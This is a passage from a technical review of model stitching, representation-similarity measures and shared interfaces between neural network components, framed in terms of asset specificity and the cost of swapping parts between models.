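| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
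| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the performance of the intact models, which seems generous for some rows. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so when it rises from 2.36 to 3.28, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls to about 40% of what it was. The smaller Gemma model has an error of 2.52 on its own, so joining its lower layers to the larger model's upper layers gives a worse system than either original model.

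Chen and colleagues may not have used the best connectors available. They trained them only to match representations at the join, because training on next-token prediction would have meant passing corrections back through the upper half of each model. Mai's results suggest that this choice can overstate the penalty, at least for early joins.

Chen and colleagues also moved a sparse autoencoder from one model to another. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a language model's representations down into more interpretable features. Researchers normally train one for each model, which takes considerable computation. The autoencoder moved through the connectors worked much less well than one trained on the new model, but it was a good starting point for further training. On the larger Pythia model, starting from it cut the computation needed to reach high quality by 30% to 50%,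 even after counting the computation used for the connectors. The autoencoder was therefore specific to an intermediate degree, because it lost much of its value when moved but its owner did not have to start again.

*BlockLLM* (2024) describes a system for running language models as a service that sends requests through blocks of LLaMA models of different sizes. Its designers considered a separate connector for every possible pair of blocks impractical, so they froze the blocks and trained one linear layer for each pair of models, to work wherever the two are joined.

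In *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023), researchers stitched the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA into chatbots whose answers fell between those of the two original models in quality. They fine-tuned the models on 52,000 instructions, so the result does not show how the parts would have worked while frozen. *KLAS* (2026) improves the choice of where to cut by comparing the next-token predictions read off at each layer of the two models. In a test with Llama 3.2 models, this raised a score for word overlap with reference answers from 0.576 to 0.593, with slightly fewer parameters.

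### Translation or shortcut?

A low stitching penalty shows that the combined network gives good answers, but not that the connector translated one network's representation into the other's. Hernandez and colleagues found the first clear evidence of this problem. They trained all 16 versions of a small residual network with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of cuts. They expected each layer to work only in place of its counterpart or a close neighbour. Instead, the lower part of one network, cut near its end, worked well under the upper part of another, cut near its beginning. Accuracy was high whenever the first network's cut was, in proportion, at least as far along as the second's.

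The harmless explanation is that the lower layers have already classified the picture, for example as a cat, so the connector needs to pass on only that label. The other, which Hernandez and colleagues call the hacking hypothesis, is that the connector produces an unrealistic signal that happens to trigger the right answer. They tested this hypothesis by measuring how far the connectors' outputs were from the representations that the upper layers normally receive. The distances were usually larger than for connectors trained to match those representations, but not by enough to settle the question.

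Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched layers within each network as well as between networks. Any sensible measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Task-loss matching did so only 64% of the time in the residual networks and 24% in the transformers, while direct matching did so every time. The researchers also trained detectors to tell a layer's normal representations from abnormal ones. The detectors usually separated the outputs of task-trained connectors from the normal representations, often completely, even where the stitched network was highly accurate.

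A network can also pass the test while relying on entirely different evidence, as Smith and colleagues showed in 2025. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reproduced the problem with a network trained on pictures in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. This network did barely better than guessing on ordinary pictures, but its lower layers worked well under the upper layers of a normal network when the researchers joined them at a late layer and used pictures with the pixel. In another experiment, connectors used coloured pixels that had not appeared in either network's training data.

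They address this with a stricter test. For each training picture, they adjust random noise until the lower network represents it in nearly the same way as the picture. They then train the connector on the noise, using the intact upper network's outputs for that noise as the targets. If both networks classify images by the same features, both should classify the noise made from a cat picture as a cat, so the targets are useful. If the lower network responds only to the pixel, the other network's outputs for the noise are useless as targets, and stitching fails. In this test, the pixel-trained network's agreement with the normal one fell to chance.

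Several points limit what these findings show. The control with random lower layers shows that a simple connector cannot produce good answers by itself, except near the input. Elsewhere, the lower layers must supply usable information. Balogh and Jelasity accept that task-loss matching can still show that two components are incompatible, and they tested only image classifiers. Direct matching, which they regard as more trustworthy, often succeeded in Csiszárik's experiments. Mai and colleagues argue that matching final representations reduces the risk of a shortcut, because the connector starts close to the target model's normal signals before it trains on any labels.

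Whether the connector translates faithfully affects the price even for a buyer who only wants the combined network to work, because a connector that relies on a shortcut may fail when the inputs change. Accuracy on one test set can therefore overstate A, the component's value elsewhere. However, some connectors have worked on images unlike those they were trained on. Mai and colleagues trained connectors on 1.1 million general pictures, to match final representations at layer 22, and then used them on satellite images without further adjustment. Their accuracy was within a point of connectors trained on satellite images, and on moths and butterflies it was as good or better.

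### The cost of a swap

The connector needs little data in easy cases. Balogh and Jelasity calculated their initial connectors from 100 images, and Athanasiadis and colleagues used 500, though both then trained them further. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) aligned pairs of image classifiers of identical design with 1,024 samples, often without information about which representation in one network corresponded to which in the other. Accuracy was similar to that of a method that had this information. Mai and colleagues used 14,260 labelled images for the satellite task. A general connector may need many more images, but its maker can train it once and use it many times.

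Connectors are also small. GPT-2 small passes 768 numbers per token between layers and GPT-2 medium passes 1,024, so a connector from the first to the second needs 768 × 1,024 weights and 1,024 offsets. That is about 0.8 million numbers, compared with roughly 350 million in the larger model. If engineers store both models' representations in advance, they can calculate the best-fitting connector in a single step of linear algebra. Training the connector through the upper layers takes more computation and requires access to those layers' weights. Even the single-step method requires the internal representations of both models, which customers who receive only finished answers do not have.

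For most of these pairs, then, c in the quasi-rent formula is small, and nearly all of the quasi-rent comes from lost performance. With a well-trained connector, image networks lose between zero and a few percentage points of accuracy. For language models, prediction error rises by 8% to 39%, even though the models in each pair came from one family and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models from different makers may split the same sentence at different places. Their representations then do not line up one to one, and a connector that handles each token separately is not enough. Chen and colleagues leave stitching across families to future work, so their figures do not show what a buyer would lose by combining parts of language models from two suppliers.

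## Do similar internal representations show that parts are interchangeable?

Each stitching test covers one pair of networks at one cut, and requires training a connector and running the combined network. A firm choosing among dozens of outside components would prefer a cheaper test. It could run the same inputs through two networks and compare their representations without joining them. If the representations were similar enough, the firm might expect to swap the components at little cost.

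### Centered kernel alignment

The usual measure of this similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Comparing the representations number by number is pointless, because each network has its own convention for what each number represents, and the representations may differ in length.

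To calculate it, put each network's representations in a table with one row per input and one column per number in the list, and subtract each column's average. If the two tables are X and Y, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX has one entry for every pair of columns, one from each network. An entry is far from zero when its two columns rise and fall together. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from 0, for no linear relation, to 1, for identical arrangements.

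Suppose four photographs show a cat by day, a cat by night, a dog by day and a dog by night. Network A passes on two numbers for each photograph. The first is 2 for a cat and −2 for a dog, and the second is 1 for day and −1 for night. Three other networks represent the same photographs differently.

| Network | What it passes on | CKA with A | Can a matrix recover A's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A's two numbers in the opposite order | 1.00 | Yes |
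| C | The animal number only | 0.97 | No, the time of day is missing |
| D | Both numbers, with the second multiplied by 4 | 0.47 | Yes |

For network C, the animal columns multiply to 16 and the day column contributes nothing, so the numerator is 16² = 256. The denominator is √(16² + 4²) × 16, or about 264. C therefore scores 0.97 even though it has lost one of A's two features. D scores less than half that, although a connector could restore its list exactly.

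CKA stays the same if someone reorders, rotates or uniformly rescales a representation. It changes if, as in D, someone stretches one direction more than another. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by multiplication by any invertible matrix cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many numbers per input as there are inputs. They also argued that the amount of variation along a direction is informative, since networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. CKA therefore gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not the upper layers depend on them.

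Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different initializations and tested how well several measures matched each layer to its counterpart in the other copies. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for older measures based on correlation. But the most similar layer in another network won't necessarily work as a replacement. Two of these networks agreed mainly in the directions along which their activations varied most, and the last hidden layer had only about ten of these, the same as the number of classes.

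Language models add a further problem, because a few of their activation values can be far larger than the rest. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) studied four small and medium-sized models in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. Between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and about 0.8 for versions with random weights. He attributes this to a few very large values dominating the calculation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also reports higher CKA for untrained language models (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612), but takes it to mean that learning makes models less alike. Under either explanation, a high score between two language models is weak evidence of compatibility unless the researchers also report the score for untrained ones.

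A measure based on neighbours is less sensitive to very large numbers. It takes the inputs that one network places closest to a given input and counts how many are also among the closest in the other network. By this measure, the trained Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 were three to six times as similar as their untrained versions, but still scored only 0.18 to 0.30 out of 1.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

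Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. They collect examples of networks whose representations have grown more alike over time, and report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances the two kinds assign between items become more similar. If a large vision model places two pictures close together, a large language model tends to place their captions close together too. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

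If they are right, asset specificity should fall as models improve. Two capable models would differ mostly in their choice of coordinates, so the quasi-rent would shrink towards the cost of an adapter. The most valuable models would also be the easiest to take apart and recombine. A supplier that held up a customer could expect to lose that customer to almost any competent rival.

The evidence for convergence depends partly on how researchers measure it. According to *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* by Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that measures of overall structure, including CKA, give the hypothesis limited support, while neighbour-based measures do support it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging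 to. *Convergence Without Understanding*, which covers models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, accepts that models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason about them. It compares this with mammals, whose early visual areas are alike across species while the areas for planning and movement differ considerably.

Even strong convergence would not settle whether components are interchangeable. The hypothesis is about which inputs a model treats as alike, but the owner of a network's upper layers needs to know whether those layers still give good answers when their input comes from another source.

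### Similar signals that a model cannot use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested this with two models from one family. The sender, Pythia-160M, and the receiver, Pythia-410M, share a general design and a tokenizer, so their tokens line up one to one. The researchers trained a matrix to map the sender's representation two-thirds of the way through its layers to the receiver's representation at the same relative depth. The translated representations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own. Cosine similarity measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, regardless of magnitude, and its maximum is 1.

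The researchers then gave the receiver 396 questions that required it to combine several facts from a passage. On its own, the receiver included the right answer in 8.84% of its replies, or about 35 questions. When they replaced its representation with the translated one, accuracy fell to 0.25%, or about one question. Putting the receiver's own representation back through the same software left accuracy unchanged, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop.

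A mismatch in length explains a little of the failure. Zhang and Xin trained the matrix to match only direction, and the lists it produced had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own. Rescaling them raised accuracy only to 0.76%. Accuracy was 0.59% when the receiver was given translated lists from the wrong questions, so the lists from the right questions were hardly more useful.

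A cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves room for this, because the error at right angles to the target can still be nearly a quarter of the list's magnitude. If the lists for all inputs share one large component, a matrix can score high by reproducing that component while losing the smaller differences between questions. Zhang and Xin didn't test this explanation, but Cárdenas Piepereit saw an extreme case. In models that read from left to right, averaging a word's representation over all its tokens gave a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 for any two words, because the first token's numbers were so large.

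The experiment is a poor test of whether translated signals can help, because the receiver could barely do the task. When Zhang and Xin had the sender write out its information as text and gave that to the receiver, the receiver scored 8.33%, no better than with no help. A receiver that gains nothing from plain text was unlikely to gain from a translated representation. The fall to 0.25% is still informative, since the replacement removed nearly all of what little ability the receiver had, but it comes from one pair of models, one task and one depth.

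Zhang and Xin's result also contrasts with that of Chen and colleagues, whose joined Pythia models predicted worse but did not collapse. Chen's measure averages over single next-token predictions, whereas Zhang and Xin's receiver had to write up to 64 tokens, and each mistake affected the tokens after it. This may explain part of the difference in results.

Zhang and Xin conclude that connectors should be trained for what the receiver does with the signal, not just to produce signals that resemble the receiver's own. Mai and colleagues' vision experiments also suggest this. Such training makes traded components more expensive to convert, because it requires access to the receiver's upper layers.

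### A preregistered test on four language models

Cárdenas Piepereit's study, first posted in August 2026, moved in stages from testing similarity to testing use. He wrote down the criteria for success before each test. First he trained a small network to translate one model's middle-layer representation of a question into another model's. He then checked whether the result was closer to the second model's representation of that question than to its representations of 19 others. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

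Next he inserted the translated representation into the target model at a single token, following a prompt that did not contain the question, and let the model write up to 25 tokens. He counted the attempt as a success if the target's representation of the text it had written was closest to its representation of the original question. As a control, he inserted the translation of a different question.

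| Source and target | Translation matched the right question | Generated text matched the right question | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

All three translations into left-to-right models looked about equally good, but only one affected the target model's output. The cause of the Mistral failures is unknown, but Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several possibilities: the model's size, its lack of instruction training, a badly chosen layer or the compression he used to fit it in memory.

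Even the positive result is modest, with 7 successes in 30 trials, and it was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The text was usually related to the question but did not answer it. When the inserted question asked for the square of 9, for example, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit disclosed that AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistics and drafted the paper under his direction, so a replication by others would be useful. The test is also harder than stitching in one respect, because the target received a single foreign list among its own, while the upper half of a stitched network gets a full set of signals from the lower half.

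### Which language models can be joined by a matrix

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, looked for what distinguishes the pairs that work. They joined nearly all of one model to the output head of another, the matrix that turns the final representation into probabilities for the next token. They trained only the connector, on 4,000 examples. Because they matched tokens by their position in the text, they could include models with different tokenizers, which Chen and colleagues had left out.

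Of the 34 pairs, the successful ones mostly had similar tokenizers. Among the 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion weights, text quality correlated at about 0.9 with the share of tokens that lined up when both tokenizers split the same passage. That share was at least 67% in the pairs that produced good text and at most 24% in those that failed. Gemma models, whose vocabulary is unusual, failed with every other family. Smaller models also failed as the source, whatever their tokenizer.

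Human raters scored text from the better pairs 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for good intact models, so the method reduced quality somewhat even where it worked.

Accuracy depended more on which model supplied the representation than on which supplied the head. On 100 multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and Llama 3 8B scored 58%. Qwen's representation scored 68% when read through Llama's head, while Llama's representation scored 48% when read through Qwen's head.

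Gorbett and Jana also took representations from lower layers of these two models. Those from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up scored 0%, and the connector worked only for the last one or two layers. They conclude that the models are similar in the form of their output but not in deeper computation.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gorbett and Jana appear to have fed the translated representations directly into the output head, skipping the target's remaining layers. Those layers normally do a lot of further processing on a middle-layer representation, so a poor score would be likely even without any mismatch between models. When Chen and colleagues joined models near the middle and kept the receiving model's upper layers, the combined models still worked, though less well. Gorbett and Jana's claim that the middle-layer connectors fitted the training data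 perfectly is also doubtful. A matrix with about 4,000 inputs could not reproduce 1.5 million token pairs exactly unless the two models' representations were already related by an exact matrix. The tiny error they report probably measures how precisely the computer solved the equations.

Their other experiment is more relevant to trade. OpenAI, Cohere, Google and others sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and customers train simple classifiers on them. Gorbett and Jana trained a classifier on one supplier's embeddings, then gave it another supplier's embeddings, converted with a fitted matrix. A film review classifier trained on OpenAI's embeddings was 93.0% accurate with those and 92.4% accurate with Cohere's. In the worst of the 16 comparisons, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.2%. The classifiers were therefore not very specific to one supplier.

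These connectors had learned from the same kind of text that the classifier would sort. When the researchers fitted them on general text such as Wikipedia, accuracy fell from about 92% to 71–86% on news articles, and from 99% to 54–80% on a second task, sorting encyclopedia entries by subject. Adding 128 examples from the task brought encyclopedia accuracy back up to 94–97%. Much of the cost of switching therefore comes from finding suitable text, which a customer with an established product probably already has.

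### The same shape in different coordinates

A matrix can also convert between the representations of some vision models that have never shared data. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on different views of the same scenes. Each model learned to predict the representation of one observation from that of another, not its pixels. One matrix approximately converted the first model's representations into the second's, even when the two views shared almost no pixels. A classifier trained on one model then worked on the other without further training.

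The prediction task allows the same changes of coordinates as a pair of linear layers, so it remains easy to translate between two models that learn the same structure. The argument requires both models to have the same objective and learn from the same environment. Two competing companies' models might not meet these conditions. On ImageNet, models trained with other common objectives were harder to align with each other.

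Doshi and colleagues distinguish two properties that are often both called "similarity". Two representations have similar geometry when inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. They share coordinates when the same directions carry the same information, so that a classifier trained on one works on the other unchanged.

Doshi and colleagues built artificial languages that generate each sentence from a tree of rules. Two languages shared the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but had different lower rules and symbols, which stand for wording. In the middle layers of small transformers trained on these languages, the representations of translated sentences had similar geometry. This happened both within one model trained on two languages and between two models each trained on one.

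To test for shared coordinates, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read an abstract feature from the single bilingual model's representations of sentences in one language, then applied it unchanged to the other. The classifier worked on the second language only if the model's training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, the model developed similar geometry but not shared coordinates, however much data it had. The amount of data needed was roughly inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

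This finding is about two languages inside one model, so it is not direct evidence about components from different models. The researchers did not try to fit a matrix mapping one language's representations to the other's, so their result doesn't show that this simple repair would have failed. The finding is relevant to specificity because even complete convergence in geometry would not remove the need for an adapter.

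### Equivalence in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define when two representations are interchangeable for a particular task. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations and Y the right answer. They are functionally equivalent for that task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

The first term is the information Z₂ adds about the answer once Z₁ is known, and the second is the reverse. Both must be zero. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, if the upper layers make the best use of what they receive, this is equivalent to requiring a perfect connector in each direction. With real connectors, which are limited, they divide the stitched network's accuracy by the intact network's in each direction and use the lower ratio.

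A successful stitch shows only that the incoming component provides enough for the layers that receive it, so showing that two components are interchangeable requires stitching in both directions. In the earlier example, networks A and C can replace each other if the task is to name the animal. If the task also includes the time of day, A's representation can still supply C's upper layers with everything they had before, but C's representation cannot do the same for A's upper layers.

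Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers across 58 image networks, and often found that a connector worked much better in one direction than in the other. When a simple connector could almost perfectly reconstruct each representation from the other, the stitched networks nearly always kept more than 95% of their accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did too, because a task may need only a small part of what a representation contains. High enough similarity in both directions is therefore sufficient for interchangeability but not necessary. Zhang and Xin measured similarity in only one direction, and their matrix left about 12% of the variation in the receiver's normalised representation unexplained, so their failure does not contradict this. Almudévar and Ortega tested no transformers and compared only networks of the same broad type.

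Which owner is exposed to hold-up also depends on which of the two swaps works. Suppose one firm owns network A's encoder, another owns its upper layers, and the only alternative partner for either is network B. The encoder's owner can leave if A's encoder works under B's upper layers, and the owner of the upper layers can leave if B's encoder works under them. CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, so it can't show which owner is exposed.

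## Can parts be made interchangeable by agreeing on an interface first?

A connector fitted to one pair of networks is useless for any other pair. If ten models each pass representations to all the others, they need 90 connectors, nine for each model, and an eleventh model would require 20 more. If the models instead connect to one shared space, each needs only two adapters, an encoder that translates its representations into the shared form and a decoder that translates shared representations into its own form. Ten models then need 20 adapters, and an eleventh would require two more.

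A shared space changes who bears c, the conversion cost in the quasi-rent formula, and how often. An owner using pairwise connectors bears it again for every new partner, whereas one who converts a component to the shared space once can then supply any member. This saving has to be weighed against any performance the component loses by conforming to a common form instead of to one partner.

### Training parts to work with the same partner

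Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, tried to make networks compatible during training, so that their parts would fit together without a connector. They trained one 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, an image dataset that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10. They cut both networks about two-thirds of the way up, joined the lower part of each to the upper part of the other, and tested the combinations on the nine shared classes without further training.

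They tried three changes to training. The simplest was to start both networks from the same random weights. The second added an output, shared by both networks, that predicted how far a picture had been rotated. Both lower parts had to supply features to this output, so they had to follow a convention it could use. The third worked in the same way, but the shared output classified pictures into the classes that the two datasets had in common.

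| How the two networks were trained | Accuracy after exchanging parts |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10.6% |
| From the same starting weights | 25.1% |
| With a shared output for rotation | 50.1% |
| With a shared output for common classes | 65.8% |
| With all three | 76.7% |
| Intact networks on their own data, for comparison | 85.6% |

The independent networks did no better than guessing. Compatibility did not reduce the networks' accuracy on their own tasks, which was 86.3% with all three changes. When both networks learned from CIFAR-10, several combinations of the methods closed the gap, so some of the remaining loss in the table comes from differences between the two sets of photographs.

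The two networks can be trained one after the other. In one version, Gygli and colleagues trained the first network, froze the shared outputs, and then trained the second network against them. Accuracy after the exchange was 72.7%, only four points lower. Making the networks compatible was much harder if each had already been pretrained separately. The rotation method then gave 19.7% instead of 50.1%, and the method with common classes gave 52.3% instead of 65.8%. This resembles Williamson's fundamental transformation, in that the parties can agree easily before they invest but not after each has adapted separately.

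Companies face a similar problem when they upgrade a model that produces embeddings. A photo search system stores an embedding of every picture and compares each new query with them. A new model's embeddings follow a different convention, so the company has to run every old picture, possibly billions of them, through the new model. Engineers call this backfilling. In economic terms, the stored embeddings are an asset specific to the old model, and backfilling is the cost of converting them.

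Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained face recognition models that can work with old embeddings. They added a second term to the training error:

total error = error with the new model's own classifier + λ × error with the old model's classifier

The classifier that used the old embeddings stays frozen, so the new embeddings have to suit it. The coefficient λ sets how much weight this requirement has.

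They tested whether the system could tell that two sets of images showed the same person, allowing one false match in 10,000. The old model, trained on half of the people in the dataset, recognised 77.9% of true matches. A new model trained independently on the whole dataset recognised none when its embeddings were compared with old ones. A new model trained with the second term recognised 80.3% to 80.6% against old embeddings. Backfilling with the independent model gave 87.0%, so the compatible model achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible improvement without backfilling. In searches for a person in a large collection, it achieved 45% to 65% of the possible improvement.

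The constraint also made the new model less accurate. Even after backfilling, the compatible models scored 1.4 to 2.0 points lower than the independent one at matching and 2.5 to 3.3 points lower at search. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) criticises such methods for giving up quality to match imperfect old embeddings.

Compatibility also weakened over successive versions. Shen and colleagues trained a third model to be compatible only with the second. It still worked with the first model's embeddings, but slightly less well than the second model had (54.0% against 56.3%), despite training on twice as much data. The method failed outright when the new model used a very different training objective, and when its embeddings could not contain negative numbers.

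### Describing inputs by comparison with fixed examples

Two makers can agree on much less than a shared classifier. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, propose that they agree only on a list of reference inputs, called anchors. Instead of passing on a network's own numbers for an input x, the engineer passes on how similar x is to each anchor:

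r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

Here e(x) is the network's representation of x, a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, and cos is cosine similarity.

Suppose network A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new picture as (0.6, 0.8). The picture's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. Network B uses the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so it represents the anchors as (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the picture as (−1.6, 1.2). The coordinates differ, but the similarities are again 0.6 and 0.8. Upper layers trained on A's similarities can therefore use B's without a connector.

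This is exact only if the two networks differ by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. If one network stretches some directions more than others, as network D did in the earlier example about CKA, the angles change and so do the similarities. Moschella and colleagues assume that separately trained networks mostly preserve angles, and test the idea on models already trained by other people.

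In one test, they used four language encoders, including two versions of BERT, to sort questions by type. They trained a classifier on one encoder's output and then gave it another's. The scores are out of 100.

| What the classifier receives | With its own encoder | With a different encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's own numbers | 91.7 | 21.5 |
| Similarities to the anchors | 88.1 | 75.9 |

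Using anchors lowered scores by 3.6 points even when no encoders were exchanged, and exchanging them lowered scores by another 12. Scores fell further when the task required finer distinctions. On photographs in 20 broad categories, one classifier scored 91.9 with its own encoder and between 76.8 and 84.3 with others. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it scored 78.9 with its own encoder and between 30.8 and 48.3 with others.

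Anchors can also be pairs of inputs that mean the same thing. The researchers trained a classifier to judge English product reviews, using English reviews as anchors. They then applied it to reviews in other languages, using encoders for those languages with translations of the same anchors. The classifier scored 82.8 in Spanish and 65.7 in Japanese, compared with 90.1 in English.

Anchors take much less work than the stitching connectors described earlier, since they need no training for each pair of components. The ImageNet results suggest that they are too crude for demanding uses, at least with the number of anchors Moschella and colleagues used. The biggest losses occurred with an encoder whose representations were longer than the list of anchors, which suggests that a longer list would help.

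### A shared space for finished models

A shared space can also be added to models whose makers never planned for one. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built such a space for language models, which they call the Universal Activation Bus. Let h_m(x) be model m's representation of a text x at a middle layer, E_m the adapter that translates it into the shared space, and D_m the adapter that translates back. They trained the adapters to meet two conditions:

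D_m(E_m(h_m(x))) ≈ h_m(x)

E_m(h_m(x)) ≈ E_n(h_n(x))

The first condition requires that translating a representation into the shared space and back return almost the same numbers. The second requires that any two models' representations of the same text end up in almost the same place in that space. Neither condition is useful alone. Adapters that sent every text to a single point would meet the second perfectly but lose all the information, while adapters that gave each model its own private region would meet the first but allow no exchange. When both hold, D_n(E_m(h_m(x))) translates from model m to model n without a connector trained for that pair.

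Kim and colleagues compared models with different tokenizers only at points in a text where every model's tokenizer ends a token. Such points are common. When the tokenizers of all but one of their models ended a token at a given point, the remaining model's tokenizer did too at least 99.8% of the time.

Kim and colleagues first trained the shared space on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, and then froze it. To join, a new model needs only its own two adapters, which its maker trains on ordinary unlabelled text. The training aims to make the model's representations recoverable after they are mapped into the shared space and back, and to place them close to the average position of the four original models. Existing members don't have to change. Kim and colleagues added OLMo-2-7B this way. With 10,000 positions of training text, they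 could pick out another model's representation of the same passage from 3,600 candidates 99.6% of the time, and more data hardly helped.

The adapters are small. For a model that passes on 3,072 numbers, the pair of adapters has 18.9 million weights, about 0.6% of the size of Llama-3.2-3B. But the training that sets up the space compares every pair of founding models, so the computation it needs grows with the square of their number.

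A single set of simple classifiers, which detect properties such as toxicity from a representation in the shared space, worked almost as well on OLMo as on the four models that supplied the training examples. But replacing a model's representation with a shared sparse autoencoder's reconstruction raised prediction error by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an autoencoder trained on that model alone.

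The most relevant test for exchanging parts is whether one model can continue another's computation. Model A processed a text up to its middle layer. The researchers translated A's representation of the last token, substituted it for model B's own, and let B's upper layers predict the next token. The result matched B's own prediction 72% to 88% of the time. The two intact models agreed only 59% to 67% of the time, so the upper layers had most of the influence on the answer. When the researchers put Llama's representation into Qwen and asked the combined model which AI model it was, it answered that it was Qwen.

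Prediction error rose by at most 0.07 when one of the four original models received the translation and by 0.27 to 0.38 when OLMo did. It rose by 0.21 to 0.92 in Chen's joined models, but their test was harder. Kim and colleagues replaced only the last token's representation, so B's upper layers could still use B's own representations of the earlier tokens. The replaced representation did matter, since setting it to zero in another test raised the error by 4.5 to 8.7. But Kim's experiment does not show that B's upper layers could work from A's lower layers alone.

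All these figures are for models that had passed a screening test. Before building the shared space, Kim and colleagues checked whether a simple matrix could translate between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how often the translated representation of a text was closest to the correct one among 4,096. Four candidates scored between 98.6% and 99.6%, while the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) scored between 0.1% and 4.7%. The same models passed with Qwen as the reference.

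Gorbett and Jana had also been unable to join Gemma models to other families, but Kim and colleagues do not explain why their five candidates failed. The components of the models that passed are specific to a group rather than to a single partner, like the oversized rail cars that any car maker could use. A buyer whose model is outside the group gains nothing from the shared space.

Kim and colleagues later added ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion weights, from the same families as the original four. All of them aligned well, but some lost a lot of information when their representations were mapped into the shared space and back. The shared space has 3,072 dimensions and OLMo's representations have 4,096. Only 73% of the variation in OLMo's representations survived, and only 59% for Qwen3-14B. Because the space stays frozen, a new model's richer representations have to fit a form that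 suited earlier and smaller models, much as Shen's new model had to accommodate old embeddings.

### A specification published before training

The shared space depends on what the founding models happened to learn. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes that developers specify the interface before anyone trains a model, as engineers do for plugs and network connections. The specification would state where in the computation one component passes a representation to another, what that representation must mean, and what the receiving component must be able to do with it. Bagheri calls the representation being passed a packet.

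For each meaning s, let Z(s) be the set of valid packets. Let t be the task the receiver still has to perform, and F(s, t) the right answer. A sender conforms if it produces a packet in Z(s) whenever its input has the meaning s. A receiver conforms if it returns F(s, t) for every packet in Z(s) and every permitted task t. Any conforming sender then works with any conforming receiver, and nobody has to test the pair. A firm could buy a conforming component from any supplier, including one that did not exist when the firm trained its own component.

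Bagheri tested how much a specification adds with eight tiny networks of 2,816 weights each. Each network looked up the value for a key and passed its result through a packet of four numbers. Four learned only the task, and the other four also learned to make the packet follow a published convention. All eight answered every question correctly on their own. When Bagheri gave one network's packet to another from the same group, the networks with the shared convention were right 100% of the time, compared with 35.65% for those without it. The estimate is imprecise with so few networks, and the interval for the difference runs from 28 to 100 percentage points.

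The first group could have merely learned to report answers in an agreed code, but this is less likely to explain the results of another experiment. The sender added two numbers, and the receiver had to add a third that the sender never saw, all modulo 4. The sender could not have known the final answer, but the packets still restored about 84% of the performance that receivers lost when their input was corrupted. Packets from senders with corrupted input restored about 5%.

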